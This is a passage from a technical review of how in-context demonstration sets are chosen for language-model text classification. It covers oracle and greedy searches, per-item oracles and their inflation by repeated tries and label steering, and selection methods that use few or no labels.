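| Greedy oracle | 78.0 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.0 |

Selection and scoring used different labels, so these figures aren't inflated by scoring each winner on the items used to choose it. Choosing the best of ten random draws gained 12.9 points. Greedy search tried 39 times as many prompts and added another 5.5 points, nearly all of it on the two datasets with more than two labels. It added less than a point on the two sentiment datasets. Zhang and colleagues also used the same 200 labels to train a selection policy by reinforcement learning, which averaged 71.4%, slightly below best-of-10.

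The gains were this large because GPT-2's random sets varied so much. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the 2.3-point spread that Li and colleagues found across newer models, picking the best of ten would gain 3.5 points, and with Gemma-3-27B's 0.8-point spread on AG News, it would gain 1.2. These estimates are a little high, because part of the measured spread is noise that won't carry over to new items.

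Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-2 with the greedy oracle beat GPT-3 Curie, a model roughly 20 times larger. Curie averaged 74.2%, or 76.3% with calibration, but they gave it only one random example set per task. This compares the top of GPT-2's range with a single draw from Curie's, so it is better evidence for the value of the search than for which model is the better classifier.

The best sets may also omit some labels, even though covering every label seems sensible. Among 100 random sets, GPT-2 classified question types best when the demonstrations covered exactly two of the six labels. On Amazon reviews, sets of four positive examples averaged 87.8%, against 83.3% for balanced sets. Wang and colleagues require one example per class, which would exclude both the two-label and the all-positive sets.

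### What average effects added

Nguyen and Wong's gains were much smaller. For each of nine yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, they split the data into a pool of 400, a development set of 200 and a test set of 500, so each search used the 600 labels in the pool and development set. On OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, average accuracy across the nine tasks was 57.5% for random sets, 58.6% for the best set seen during the search, and 58.9% for the most influential examples.

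The maximum gap of 16.3 points in their abstract is between prompts built from the top and bottom fifths of the examples, on one task with one model, LLaMA-13B. Averaged over all nine tasks, the gap was 6.0 points for LLaMA-13B, 3.5 for LLaMA-7B, and less than 1 for GPT-J and OPT-6.7B. For OPT-6.7B on the task with the smallest test set, the examples ranked best did 8.4 points worse than those ranked worst.

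Chang and Jia found larger gains, perhaps because their prompts had only three or four demonstrations, so each one mattered more. They kept the 20 highest-scoring examples from a pool of 1,000 and tested 50 prompts drawn at random from those 20, rather than using the scores to build a single best set. Across five classification datasets, CondAcc raised mean accuracy from 65.2% to 72.4% on GPT-J and from 63.8% to 72.0% on OPT-13B. A second method, which fits a linear model of each example's effect at each position in the prompt, reached 72.4% on GPT-J and 69.1% on OPT-13B.

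This score is still an average over random prompts, so it isn't strictly an oracle score. A search can raise the low end of the range as well as the high end. For OPT-13B on AG News, the worst of the 50 prompts improved from 64.2% to 83.6%. But on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the worst prompt stayed at about 50% for both models.

Chang and Jia scored about 50,000 prompts for each model and dataset, using 50 development items per class, and the largest run took more than 500 GPU hours. They estimate that the method needs at least 10,000 prompts to work well. Its performance seems to come mostly from the development labels. When Chang and Jia discarded the pool's labels and let the search pair each text with every possible label, GPT-J still averaged 71.3% with the selected examples, even though some of them had the wrong label.

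*Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by estimating most of the scores. The method runs the model on a few reference prompts, calculates how the model's output responds to small changes in the input, and extrapolates to other prompts. The paper reports errors below 1%, but these are squared relative errors. The loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct labels. For greedy search on film reviews, the reported error of 0.20% means that the estimated loss is typically off by about 4.5%, which could easily change the order of two similar sets.

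They used these estimates to run both greedy search and average-effect scoring on DeepSeek-7B. The table shows F1 on the test set, in percent.

| Selection rule | Film reviews | Customer reviews | Sentiment of poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9 | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Greedy | 94.2 | 95.7 | 74.1 |
| Average effect | 91.6 | 97.0 | 76.6 |

Neither search is consistently better, so taking account of the examples already chosen doesn't seem to give greedy search a decisive advantage. The large gains over random sets may come mostly from repairing a prompt that was working badly. The random baseline of 76.9 on the film-review dataset looks low for a model of this size. On the same dataset, Wang and colleagues got 94.9% accuracy from Llama 3-8B with one random example per class and 94.7% with no examples, although their model and metric were different.

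### Spending fewer queries

Best-of-N search uses as much computation on weak candidates as on promising ones. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Its algorithm, CASE, keeps a list of ten leading sets and five challengers. A linear model predicts each set's score from how similar its examples are to the development items. In each round, CASE draws some new random challengers, tests the set that would most reduce uncertainty about the ranking, and updates the linear model. It stops when no challenger seems likely to beat the leaders by more than a small margin.

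Purohit and colleagues tested CASE with five worked examples per prompt on five reasoning datasets, none of which was for text classification. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy averaged 61.6% with random example sets and 72.5% with sets chosen by CASE. On the dataset closest to classification, which has yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 84.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CASE needed 480 model calls, compared with 3,619 for an earlier search method.

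They also tried scoring each candidate set once and keeping the best one, which averaged 68.5%. This simple search achieved about two thirds of the gain. Purohit and colleagues say that it tends to overfit the development set, which is plausible with only 20 items.

These searches differ greatly in what they consume:

| Search | Labelled pool | Development labels | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|
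| Best of 10, Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 10 prompts |
| Greedy, Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 394 prompts |
| Influence, Nguyen and Wong | 400 | 200 | about 30 prompts or more per example |
| CondAcc, Chang and Jia | 1,000 | 50 per class | about 50,000 prompts |
| CASE, Purohit and colleagues | 1,800 to 97,467 | 20 | 480 model calls on GSM8K |

CASE uses 20 development labels, but it also needs a labelled pool to select examples from, and that pool is the whole training set. A trained classifier is again the fair comparison, and Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning can work very well with about 100 labelled examples. The searches are more useful for measuring what prompting can do than for deciding how to build a classifier.

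### When an exhaustive search picks the wrong prompt

Even a search that tries every prompt can miss the best one, because it judges them on a finite amount of data. In *Why is prompting hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) checked this on a small problem, training simple predictors on sequences of zeros and ones from known random sources. Because they knew the sources, they could calculate the best prompt and compare it with the one an exhaustive search chose.

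In one experiment, the training sequences came from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task was to predict the 70% coin. The best prompt is all heads, because it rules out the 20% coin fastest, even though the 70% coin rarely produces such a run. There are only 2,046 possible prompts of up to ten flips. But with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the search was much less likely to find the best prompt at this length than with prompts of up to five flips, even when it scored each prompt on a very large sample. In some settings, more data made the search less likely to find the best prompt.

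A harder experiment used a simulated gambler with two slot machines and prompts of eight plays. The search found a best prompt only about 80% of the time, even with 100,000 simulated runs per prompt.

Wenliang and colleagues explain the coin result by noting that many prompts are almost as good as the best one, so chance differences in the data determine which scores highest. They caution that their simplified setting doesn't support definite claims about real language models. If language models behave similarly, choosing the wrong example set matters little to an evaluator who only wants the oracle's accuracy, because that set is nearly as good as the best one. Explaining why a particular set scored highest is riskier, because a different sample of development items might have led to a quite different set.

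Their experiments also suggest that demonstrations may not be the best kind of prompt. In a task where the source switched between two coins, ordinary samples from the task had to be three to eight times as long as the best prompt to work equally well. Even an exhaustive search over demonstration sets could therefore miss the best prompt.

Someone could therefore reach the greedy oracle's 78.0% accuracy for GPT-2 with four examples from those pools, in that template, after 394 trials.

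### Whether good sets transfer between models

The best examples for one model are mostly not the best for another. Nguyen and Wong found that at most four examples per task were among the most or least influential for all seven models, although models from the same family agreed more often. Chang and Jia compared the 20-example subsets they selected for different models. Any two subsets shared one to four examples, more than the 0.4 expected by chance. The correlation between two models' example scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.76.

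A low overlap doesn't mean a set will fail on another model, because there may be many good sets. GPT-J and OPT-13B shared four film-review examples. Averaged over all 24 orders, these four gave 88.6% accuracy on GPT-J and 87.3% on OPT-13B, compared with 77.8% and 68.5% for random prompts. They also gave 89.8% on OPT-6.7B, even though only one of the four was in that model's own subset. Examples can also transfer between datasets. The examples CondAcc selected for GPT-J on short film reviews raised its accuracy on another dataset of longer reviews from 86.5% to 90.5%.

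Tests of whether whole sets transfer between models give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues took sets that their learned policy had chosen for GPT-2 and used them on GPT-3 models without calibration. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 points on Ada, the smallest, and fell by 4.5 on Babbage. They didn't test the greedy oracle's sets this way. Transfer worked better for Purohit and colleagues, whose 72.5% on GPT-3.5-turbo came from sets that CASE had chosen using the much smaller Mistral-7B. Sets chosen with Llama2-7B averaged 71.5%. Worked solutions to reasoning problems may transfer better than bare labels, since they also show the model how to approach the problem.

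An evaluator comparing several models should therefore repeat the search for each one, using the same pool and budget. The best set found for another model is still worth trying, since it adds only one more prompt to evaluate.

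## Choosing examples separately for each test item

Even with the best single demonstration set, the model misclassifies some items. A per-item oracle can choose a different set for each item. *D.Va* (2025), which proposes a practical selection method, treats this as the ideal case. The oracle needs each item's true label, so it is useful only as a measurement, and it isn't obvious what it measures.

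### Searching with the answer in hand

Cui and Sachan built per-item oracles for eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and EZStance, a task in which the model classifies a text as in favor of a target, against it or neutral.

Cui and Sachan first shortlist candidate demonstrations for each item. Two retrieval programs rank the pool, one by shared words and the other by similarity of meaning. Each ranks it twice, once by similarity to the item together with its true answer and once by similarity to the true answer alone. Cui and Sachan take the top candidates from all four rankings, then add an equal number at random from the lower half, in case some dissimilar examples are useful.

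A greedy search then fills the prompt, choosing each demonstration $c_i$ by the probability it gives the true answer $y$:

$$c_i = \arg\max_{c} \; p(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, c, x)$$

The search stops at eight demonstrations. Each item falls into one of three zones: the model answers it correctly with no demonstrations, answers it correctly only with the oracle's demonstrations, or fails even with them. The idea comes from educational psychology, where the middle zone covers what a learner can do with help but not alone. Cui and Sachan add the shares of items in the first two zones to get the accuracy that in-context learning could ideally reach.

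Cui and Sachan compare the oracle with KATE, which picks the examples most similar to the item without using the item's answer. KATE's accuracy was around 20 points lower, averaged over the two tasks. They conclude that the potential of in-context learning "remains largely untapped". They regard even the oracle's result as a lower bound, because a larger pool or a better search would move some items from the third zone to the second.

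Part of the 20-point gap comes from the scoring. An item that the model gets right with no demonstrations stays in the first zone even if demonstrations would make the model get it wrong. KATE is scored only on the answers the model gives with demonstrations, and the demonstrations made enough right answers wrong to lower some models' scores by up to 14 points on GSM8K and 18 on EZStance. A fairer comparison would also credit KATE with every item that the model gets right without demonstrations. This could close much of the gap for the models that lost the most.

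Using the answer in the retrieval step is a bigger concern. On EZStance the answer is one of three words, so ranking the pool by the answer alone should put examples with the correct label at the top. Cui and Sachan don't report which labels the chosen demonstrations had, but eight examples with the correct label would be an obvious way to raise that label's probability. On GSM8K the answer includes a worked solution, so the same ranking finds problems with similar solutions. That still leaks information, but the model has to follow a method and can't just repeat a word. The objections below apply mainly to classification.

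### How extra tries raise the score

If a random demonstration set gets an item right with probability $\rho$, at least one of $K$ sets does so with probability $1-(1-\rho)^K$, as in the toy example. Random guessing among four labels has $\rho = 0.25$ on every item, so ten tries per item give an oracle score of 94%. The score is 98% with three labels, as in EZStance, and only 12% with 77 labels, as in the bank dataset, so the problem is worst on tasks with few labels.

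The same issue affects pass@k, the share of problems a reasoning model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that this score approaches 1 as $k$ grows on any problem with a nonzero chance of success, and so "confounds true capability with random chance". *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results because guessing inflates the scores, and text classification is a multiple-choice test with the same options for every item.

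This also weakens the claim that the oracle understates the ideal. The claim is true if "ideal" means that, for each test item, some demonstration set produces the right answer. But a model that can be made to give any of three labels would score close to 100% by that standard, whether or not it can tell the labels apart.

Real models do much better than guessing on most items, and data from Wang and colleagues can be used to estimate how much extra tries would raise the models' scores. They ran Llama 3-8B with 1,000 random demonstration sets for each question in a sample from TREC, a dataset with six question types, and grouped the questions by how often the model got them right. The last three columns show the result of applying the formula to each group's mean success rate.

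| Sets that give the right answer | Share of questions | Mean success rate | At least one of 10 | At least one of 30 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 64.4% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% to 75% | 22.1% | 48.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% to 30% | 6.0% | 21.1% | 90.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Under 10% | 7.4% | 3.2% | 27.8% | 62.3% | 96.1% |
| All questions | | about 74% | about 94% | about 97% | over 99% |

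The shares are consistent with a sample of 149 questions, which would put only 11 in the hardest group. Those 11 account for most of the rise after the first ten tries.

The oracle figures are too high because they treat all the questions in a group as equally hard. The formula is concave in $\rho$, so a group of mixed questions has lower coverage than a group of identical questions with the same mean $\rho$. With 100 tries, for example, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 3% adds 95 percentage points to coverage, while raising it from 3% to 6% adds less than 5. In the extreme case, 32% of the questions in the hardest group would be answered correctly with 10% of example sets, the top of the group's range, and the rest would never be answered correctly. The oracle could then solve no more than 32% of that group, however many sets it tried.

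Assuming this kind of extreme split in every group gives a lower limit, and assuming identical questions gives an upper limit. The table shows both limits for three of the ten combinations of model and dataset that Wang and colleagues tested. SST-5 is a set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment.

| Model and dataset | Labels | Mean accuracy | Per-item oracle, 10 sets | Per-item oracle, 100 sets | Blind guesser, 10 tries |
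|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, TREC | 6 | 74% | 93–94% | 95–100% | 84% |
| Llama 3-8B, SST-5 | 5 | 49% | 63–66% | 67–91% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 4 | 81% | 86% | 86–89% | 94% |

On two of these three datasets, random guessing with ten tries per item gets a higher oracle score than Qwen. One of them is AG News, where Qwen averages 81% and guessing averages 25%. Qwen tends to give the same answer whatever the demonstrations are, so extra tries seldom help it. Inconsistent answers therefore raise a per-item oracle score, which is odd for a measure of ability.

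An evaluator who keeps the result of every trial doesn't need these limits. If $c$ of $n$ sampled sets got an item right, the chance that $K$ of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses this estimator for pass@k. Averaging the estimator over the items gives the oracle score for any $K$ up to $n$, without assuming how difficulty varies within a group.

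A selection rule without access to the label seems able to recover little of the oracle's lead. Wang and colleagues' method, which evaluates up to 30 random sets per item, raised Llama's accuracy on TREC to only 79.2%. Zhang and colleagues' gradient-based method improved accuracy by an average of 6% when it chose demonstrations for each item instead of once for the whole task.

### Pushing the model toward a label

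The coverage formula describes demonstrations chosen at random. A search that uses the true label can do better, because some demonstrations push a model toward a particular label regardless of the test item.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) showed how strongly the labels in demonstrations can sway a model's answers. Six pretrained-only models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified descriptions of dogs and cats. They got 51% to 86% of the dog items right with a balanced set of eight demonstrations, but at most 12% when all eight were labeled "cat". In a version with four animals, accuracy fell from 78–92% to zero on all three models tested.

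A per-item oracle choosing between an all-cat set and an all-dog set would score nearly perfectly, as it would with the always-Positive and always-Negative prompts described earlier. Liu could also read the correct answer almost perfectly from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, before later layers replaced it with the label from the demonstrations. The output from such a prompt therefore shows very little about what the model has computed.

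Every set that Wang and colleagues drew had exactly one demonstration per class, so a majority label can't explain their results. But the order was random, and order can also affect the model's answer. In Liu's experiment, one correctly labelled dog example among seven cat labels raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last, and had no effect if it came first. Cui and Sachan's search can choose both the mix of labels and their order.

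Models can also copy labels from similar texts. When a demonstration was identical to the test item, the models in *Z-ICL* (2022) repeated its label over 90% of the time if the label was correct and over 70% of the time if it was wrong. A retrieval step that looks for close matches with the right answer will benefit from this copying.

The labels of the demonstrations don't always influence predictions so strongly. Liu's tasks were very simple, and putting the prompt in chat format cut the accuracy gap to 18 points for one instruction-tuned Llama model. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that the majority label had less influence on larger and instruction-tuned models in a sentiment task with four demonstrations. However, *BiasICL* (2025) found that how often models predicted a positive label for medical images rose almost linearly with the number of demonstrations that had that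 label.

Mixed sets of false labels are a less extreme test. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations in which a fixed rule had swapped every label. The model followed the swapped labels on 53% of short film reviews but only 21% of AG News articles. Accuracy on AG News still fell from 85.6% with correct labels to 43.9%. About 35% of the answers were therefore neither the true label nor the one the rule implied, so the swapped labels seem to have confused the model more than they steered it. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found clearer steering in older models. As the number of false demonstrations rose to 40, the models became twice as likely to choose the specific false label the demonstrations implied. Neither experiment searched for the most effective set for each item, so both probably understate what an oracle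 could do.

Recent commercial models are still vulnerable to wrong labels in their examples. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested models built to choose from a fixed list of options, giving them labelled examples similar to each item. Wrong labels did more damage when they all named the same wrong option than when they were spread over several. The difference was 13.8 points for Jev, the main model in the study, and 2.8 to 10.1 points for six others on new items from public datasets.

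### Searching just as hard for a wrong label

If an oracle's score mixes ability with steering, an evaluator can measure the steering directly. For each item, they fix a wrong label in advance and run the same search for demonstrations that produce it. Let $h(x, z)$ equal 1 if a search aimed at label $z$ makes the model give that label to item $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $y_x$ as the true label and $z_x$ as the chosen wrong one, the quantity of interest is

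$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \big[\,h(x, y_x) - h(x, z_x)\,\big]$$

Suppose the ordinary oracle reaches the true label on 95% of items. If the search for wrong labels succeeds on 90%, the demonstrations can produce almost any answer, and the 95% is very little evidence that the model can classify. If the search succeeds on only 20%, demonstrations produce true answers much more easily than false ones, and the oracle's score is stronger evidence.

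The comparison is only fair if both searches use the same pool, number of candidates and number of steps. With Cui and Sachan's procedure, the retrieval step must also use the wrong label in place of the true one. All the demonstrations keep their correct labels, but the control is still a meaningful test because Qiu and colleagues showed that correctly labelled examples can mislead a model badly.

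The true label still has an advantage on items that the model gets right without demonstrations, so a cleaner test uses only the items it gets wrong. For example, if the model labels a text "neutral" when it is actually in favor of its target, one search tries to change the answer to "in favor" and the other to "against". Both searches then have to change the model's initial answer. If they succeed about equally often, the middle zone mostly measures steering. Two-label tasks have no third label, so the evaluator could instead compare items on which the label being sought had a similar probability before any demonstrations were added.

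Cui and Sachan didn't run this control, and no published study seems to have run it with demonstrations chosen from an ordinary pool. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) caused wrong predictions by altering the text of the demonstrations, which is a stronger intervention than choosing among them.

The closest evidence is from *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which added background sentences to the input instead of demonstrations. It searched for additions that would change decisions four systems had initially got right to a wrong option fixed in advance. With up to 64 tries per item, the search succeeded on 61% to 73% of decisions, compared with 2% to 8% for a single neutral sentence. Human annotators judged most of the successful additions they checked to be natural and to leave the correct answer unchanged. If searches over demonstrations work as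 well, a large part of a per-item oracle's score could come from steering the model to a chosen answer.

Wang and colleagues' success rates allow a rough version of the control for random sets. The chance that at least one of $K$ sets gives a wrong answer is $1-\rho^K$. For Llama on TREC, at least one of ten sets gives a wrong answer for 44% to 56% of questions, and at least one gives the right answer for 93% to 94%. The model clearly favors the correct label here, even though any of five wrong labels counts as a wrong answer. With 100 sets, the grouped results only place the share of questions with a wrong answer between 45% and 99%, which is too wide a range to show much. Recording the label the model gave in every trial would resolve this uncertainty without additional trials.

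### Items that no prompt solves

A per-item oracle is most informative about the items it fails on. Demonstrations can easily push a model toward a label, so an item is worth reading if none of the demonstrations tried in the search lead the model to the official label. That label may be wrong, the text may fit two labels, or the model may strongly favor another answer.

A few failures are weak evidence, however. If $K$ random sets all fail, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the item's success rate is below $1-0.05^{1/K}$, which is 26% after ten failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

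On AG News, 13.9% of the articles fell into Qwen's hardest group, where only 0.2% of random demonstration sets led Qwen to the right answer. Even an oracle choosing among 100 random sets for each article would therefore stay below 90% accuracy. To raise accuracy, an evaluator would do better to check those articles' labels or rewrite the instruction than to keep drawing random demonstrations.

The unsolved items differ from model to model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the hardest group held 25.8% of items for Llama and 9.9% for Qwen. Cui and Sachan measured how much the hardest groups of two models overlap by dividing the number of shared items by the size of the smaller group. The overlap averaged 0.42 on GSM8K and 0.53 on EZStance. An item that stays unsolved across many models is a good candidate for a labeling error, while one that stays unsolved for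 a single model more likely reflects a weakness of that model.

When Cui and Sachan fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, those in the third zone were also the hardest to learn, followed by the second and then the first. This supports treating the zones as a ranking of difficulty, at least in mathematics, where models rarely get answers right by guessing.

Finding the hard items without their labels is less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained small models to flag items for which random demonstrations were unlikely to work, and 88.3% of the flagged items belonged to the hardest group. But the models flagged only 2.2% of all items, while the hardest group made up 4% to 41% of items depending on the dataset, so they missed most of the hard items.

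## Choosing examples with few or no extra labels

A user with only five labelled examples can't run the searches described so far, which need hundreds of extra labels or the test item's own label. But they can reuse those five examples to compare prompts. In 2021, Perez and colleagues tested this method by comparing the prompts it picks with the worst, average and best candidates. Their results were discouraging, and several later studies tried to do better.

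### Reusing five labels

Perez and colleagues ran most of their experiment on LAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 relations, such as where a person was born. For each relation, they compared up to 16 wordings of the prompt, with an average of 12. The candidates differed only in wording, because every prompt contained the same five demonstrations and the results were averaged over all 120 orders. The experiment was about choosing wordings, but someone choosing between example sets faces the same problem of ranking prompts with very few labels.

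Their first method, leave-one-out cross-validation, scores a wording in four steps:

1. Put four of the five examples in the prompt as demonstrations, and ask the model for the answer to the fifth.
2. Record the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer.
3. Repeat until each example has been the fifth once.
4. Average the five losses.

The user then picks the wording with the lowest average. For a wording $w$ and examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_5, y_5)$, the score is

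$$\text{CV}(w) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} -\log p(y_i \mid w, D_{-i}, x_i)$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the set of demonstrations without example $i$. This only picks a wording. Estimating the accuracy of the winner from the same labels takes a second, outer round of cross-validation, known as nested cross-validation.

The second method, minimum description length, reveals the examples one at a time. The model predicts the first answer with no demonstrations, the second after seeing the first example, and so on until it predicts the fifth after seeing four:

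$$\text{MDL}(w) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} -\log p(y_i \mid w, D_{1:i-1}, x_i)$$

The name comes from data compression. The more probability a model assigns to the correct answers, the fewer bits it takes to store them, so the wording with the lowest loss gives the shortest description. This method takes less compute than cross-validation because it gets all five losses from one pass through the prompt, while cross-validation needs five passes. But a wording's score depends partly on how well it works with few or no demonstrations, which isn't how the user will use it.

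Both methods use the loss because accuracy on five examples can take only six values, so 12 wordings would always produce ties. But one example can decide the result. Suppose one wording gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.02, and another gives each a probability of 0.3. The first is better on four of the five examples, but its average loss is 1.25, compared with 1.20 for the second, so cross-validation picks the second.

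Perez and colleagues tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. The wordings that the two methods picked were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and best wordings. This implies a gap of roughly 6 to 12 points, of which selection recovered 1 to 5. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the best wording was chosen by its accuracy on held-out items, which inflates its score.

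The gains were also unreliable. For models with 0.1 to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation chose a better-than-average wording only about 56% of the time, and minimum description length did so about 55% of the time. Across all model sizes, the chance of losing around 13 points was about 27%. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. But 5% of the time, its choice was 40 points worse than average.

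Results were similar on three classification tasks with three or four wordings each. On CommitmentBank, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, the chance that the wording chosen by cross-validation beat the average wording ranged from 1% to 83%, depending on the model. The range may be this wide partly because the dataset has only 56 validation items.

### Why five labels are too few

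Suppose one wording is 5 points more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of items. Then only the better wording is right on 12.5% of items, and only the worse one is right on 7.5%. If a user compares them on five labeled items, the better wording has a 37% chance of getting more right, the worse one has a 20% chance, and the chance of a tie is 43%. A user who breaks ties by tossing a coin picks the better wording 59% of the time, barely better than the 50% they would get by ignoring the labels and choosing at random.

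The same reasoning extends to many candidates. Suppose their true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each measured score adds independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$. If the highest of $N$ draws is on average $m$ standard deviations above the mean, the best candidate's true accuracy is $m\sigma$ above average. The candidate with the highest measured score appears to be $m\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above average, but only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of that lead is real. Dividing the real lead by $m\sigma$ gives the expected share of the gap that selection closes:

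$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

The number of candidates cancels out, so what matters is the size of the real differences relative to the noise. The table uses the earlier formula for noise on shared items, $\tau = \sqrt{d/2n}$, and assumes that any two prompts differ in correctness on 20% of items.

| Labelled items used to choose | Noise in each score (points) | Share of gap closed if true spread is 2 points | Share of gap closed if true spread is 5 points |
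|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.1 | 14% | 33% |
| 40 | 5.0 | 37% | 71% |
| 250 | 2.0 | 71% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 89% | 98% |

The best of 12 candidates is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a gap of 6 to 12 points implies that the LAMA wordings had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. With five labels and a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula predicts that selection closes 33% of the gap, which is in the middle of the range that Perez and colleagues found.

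The formula also predicts a large improvement with 40 labels, but the experiments didn't show one. With 5 to 40 labels, on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, neither method improved consistently. Sampling noise can explain the poor result with five labels, but it can't fully explain the results with more. One possible reason is that a wording's loss is a poor guide to its accuracy, which extra labels wouldn't fix. Another is that the extra labels also went into the prompt as demonstrations, which may have changed how much the wording mattered.

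Other remedies failed too. Penalizing wordings whose loss varied a lot between orders made almost no difference, and three alternative criteria did no better. Extra computation beyond one full round of cross-validation didn't help either, so more efficient searches such as Purohit and colleagues' CASE don't solve this problem.

### Choosing with up to 1,000 labels

Li and colleagues asked a similar question in 2025 with far more labels. They used up to 1,000 development items to choose among up to 128 orders of the same demonstrations. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the oracle's accuracy, and 128 orders reached 99%. When they varied the number of development items from 50 to 1,000, accuracy levelled off at around 250 items.

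It is tempting to compare this 98–99% with the 20–40% that Perez and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. One is a share of the oracle's accuracy and the other is a share of the gap between average and oracle:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{chosen}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}} \qquad\qquad g = \frac{A_{\text{chosen}} - A_{\text{average}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{average}}}$$

A selection method can do well on the first measure and still do worse than choosing at random. In a second experiment, Perez and colleagues used 32 labelled examples to choose training settings for a fine-tuned model. The average setting scored 73.9, the best scored 77.2, and the one that cross-validation picked scored 73.0. That is 95% of the oracle's score, but the share of the gap is −27% because the chosen setting scored below the average.

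To convert one measure into the other, we also need the average prompt's share of the oracle's accuracy, $r_0 = A_{\text{average}}/A_{\text{oracle}}$:

$$g = \frac{r - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

Li and colleagues tested 12 open models on three classification datasets. Averaged over the 36 combinations, accuracy was 54.2% with a random order, 58.8% with the chosen order and 59.8% with the oracle. The chosen order reached 98.4% of the oracle's accuracy, but a random order already reached 90.7%. The search closed 83% of the gap between a random order and the oracle, at least twice the share closed by selection with five labels.

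This may also explain why accuracy seemed to level off at 250 items. If the true spread is 2 points, roughly what reordering produces, the noise formula predicts that going from 250 to 1,000 items raises the share of the gap closed from 71% to 89%. The gap is 5.6 points, so this adds only about one point of accuracy, which is easy to miss on a chart.

The averages include some unusual cases. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on DBpedia, a random order averaged only 32.6%, but the search found one that scored 63.7%. Without this combination, the share of the gap falls only slightly, to 80%. With Gemma-7B on the same dataset, the chosen order scored 83.8%, below the average of 84.7%, even with 1,000 development items.

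The search also chose only the order, not the examples, and a user can't reuse a good order from another task. When Li and colleagues applied the best order for one set of math problems to another set, accuracy was about the same as with a random order. In one direction, the transferred order scored 14.5% and the random order 14.8%. In the other, accuracy was 40.0% with either order.

### Judging prompts without labels

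A user may have no spare labels at all. Most of the bad orders that Lu and colleagues found made the model give too many items the same label, and it takes no correct labels to notice that. Their method first asks the model to write new examples in the style of the demonstrations, using each of the 24 possible orders of four demonstrations. It throws away the labels the model wrote, since they may be wrong, and keeps the texts. The model then classifies these texts with each order in turn. If an order gives a share $q_v$ of the texts the label $v$, its global entropy is

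$$-\sum_{v} q_v \log q_v$$

With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest entropy and averaged their accuracy. Across eleven classification datasets and six models, random orders averaged 60.8%, the high-entropy orders 66.7%, and the four best orders 72.4%. The method therefore closed about half of the gap between random orders and the four best, without any labels beyond those in the prompt.

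They also tested splitting the four labelled examples in half and using one half to compare prompts. On film reviews, this raised average accuracy across four GPT-2 models from 65.3% to 68.4%, closing 17% of the gap. Global entropy, which compares prompts using many unlabelled texts instead of two labelled ones, raised it to 77.3%, closing 66% of the gap.

Entropy rewards a prompt for giving varied answers, even if they are random. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, use a stricter criterion, mutual information, which also requires the model to be confident about each item. If $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the labels for text $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions over $N$ texts, the score is

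$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term is high if the model uses all the labels, and the second is low if it is sure of each answer. A prompt that makes the model answer at random with 50–50 probabilities scores zero.

They tested 20 wordings on each of eight classification and open-ended datasets, using 500 unlabelled inputs per dataset. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing the wording by mutual information closed 90% of the gap between the average and best wordings, and found the best wording on three datasets. The method was less reliable on smaller models. On two datasets, hardly any wording beat chance on any model. Excluding those two, the method chose an above-average wording 83% of the time across all eight models, and every time for the two largest.

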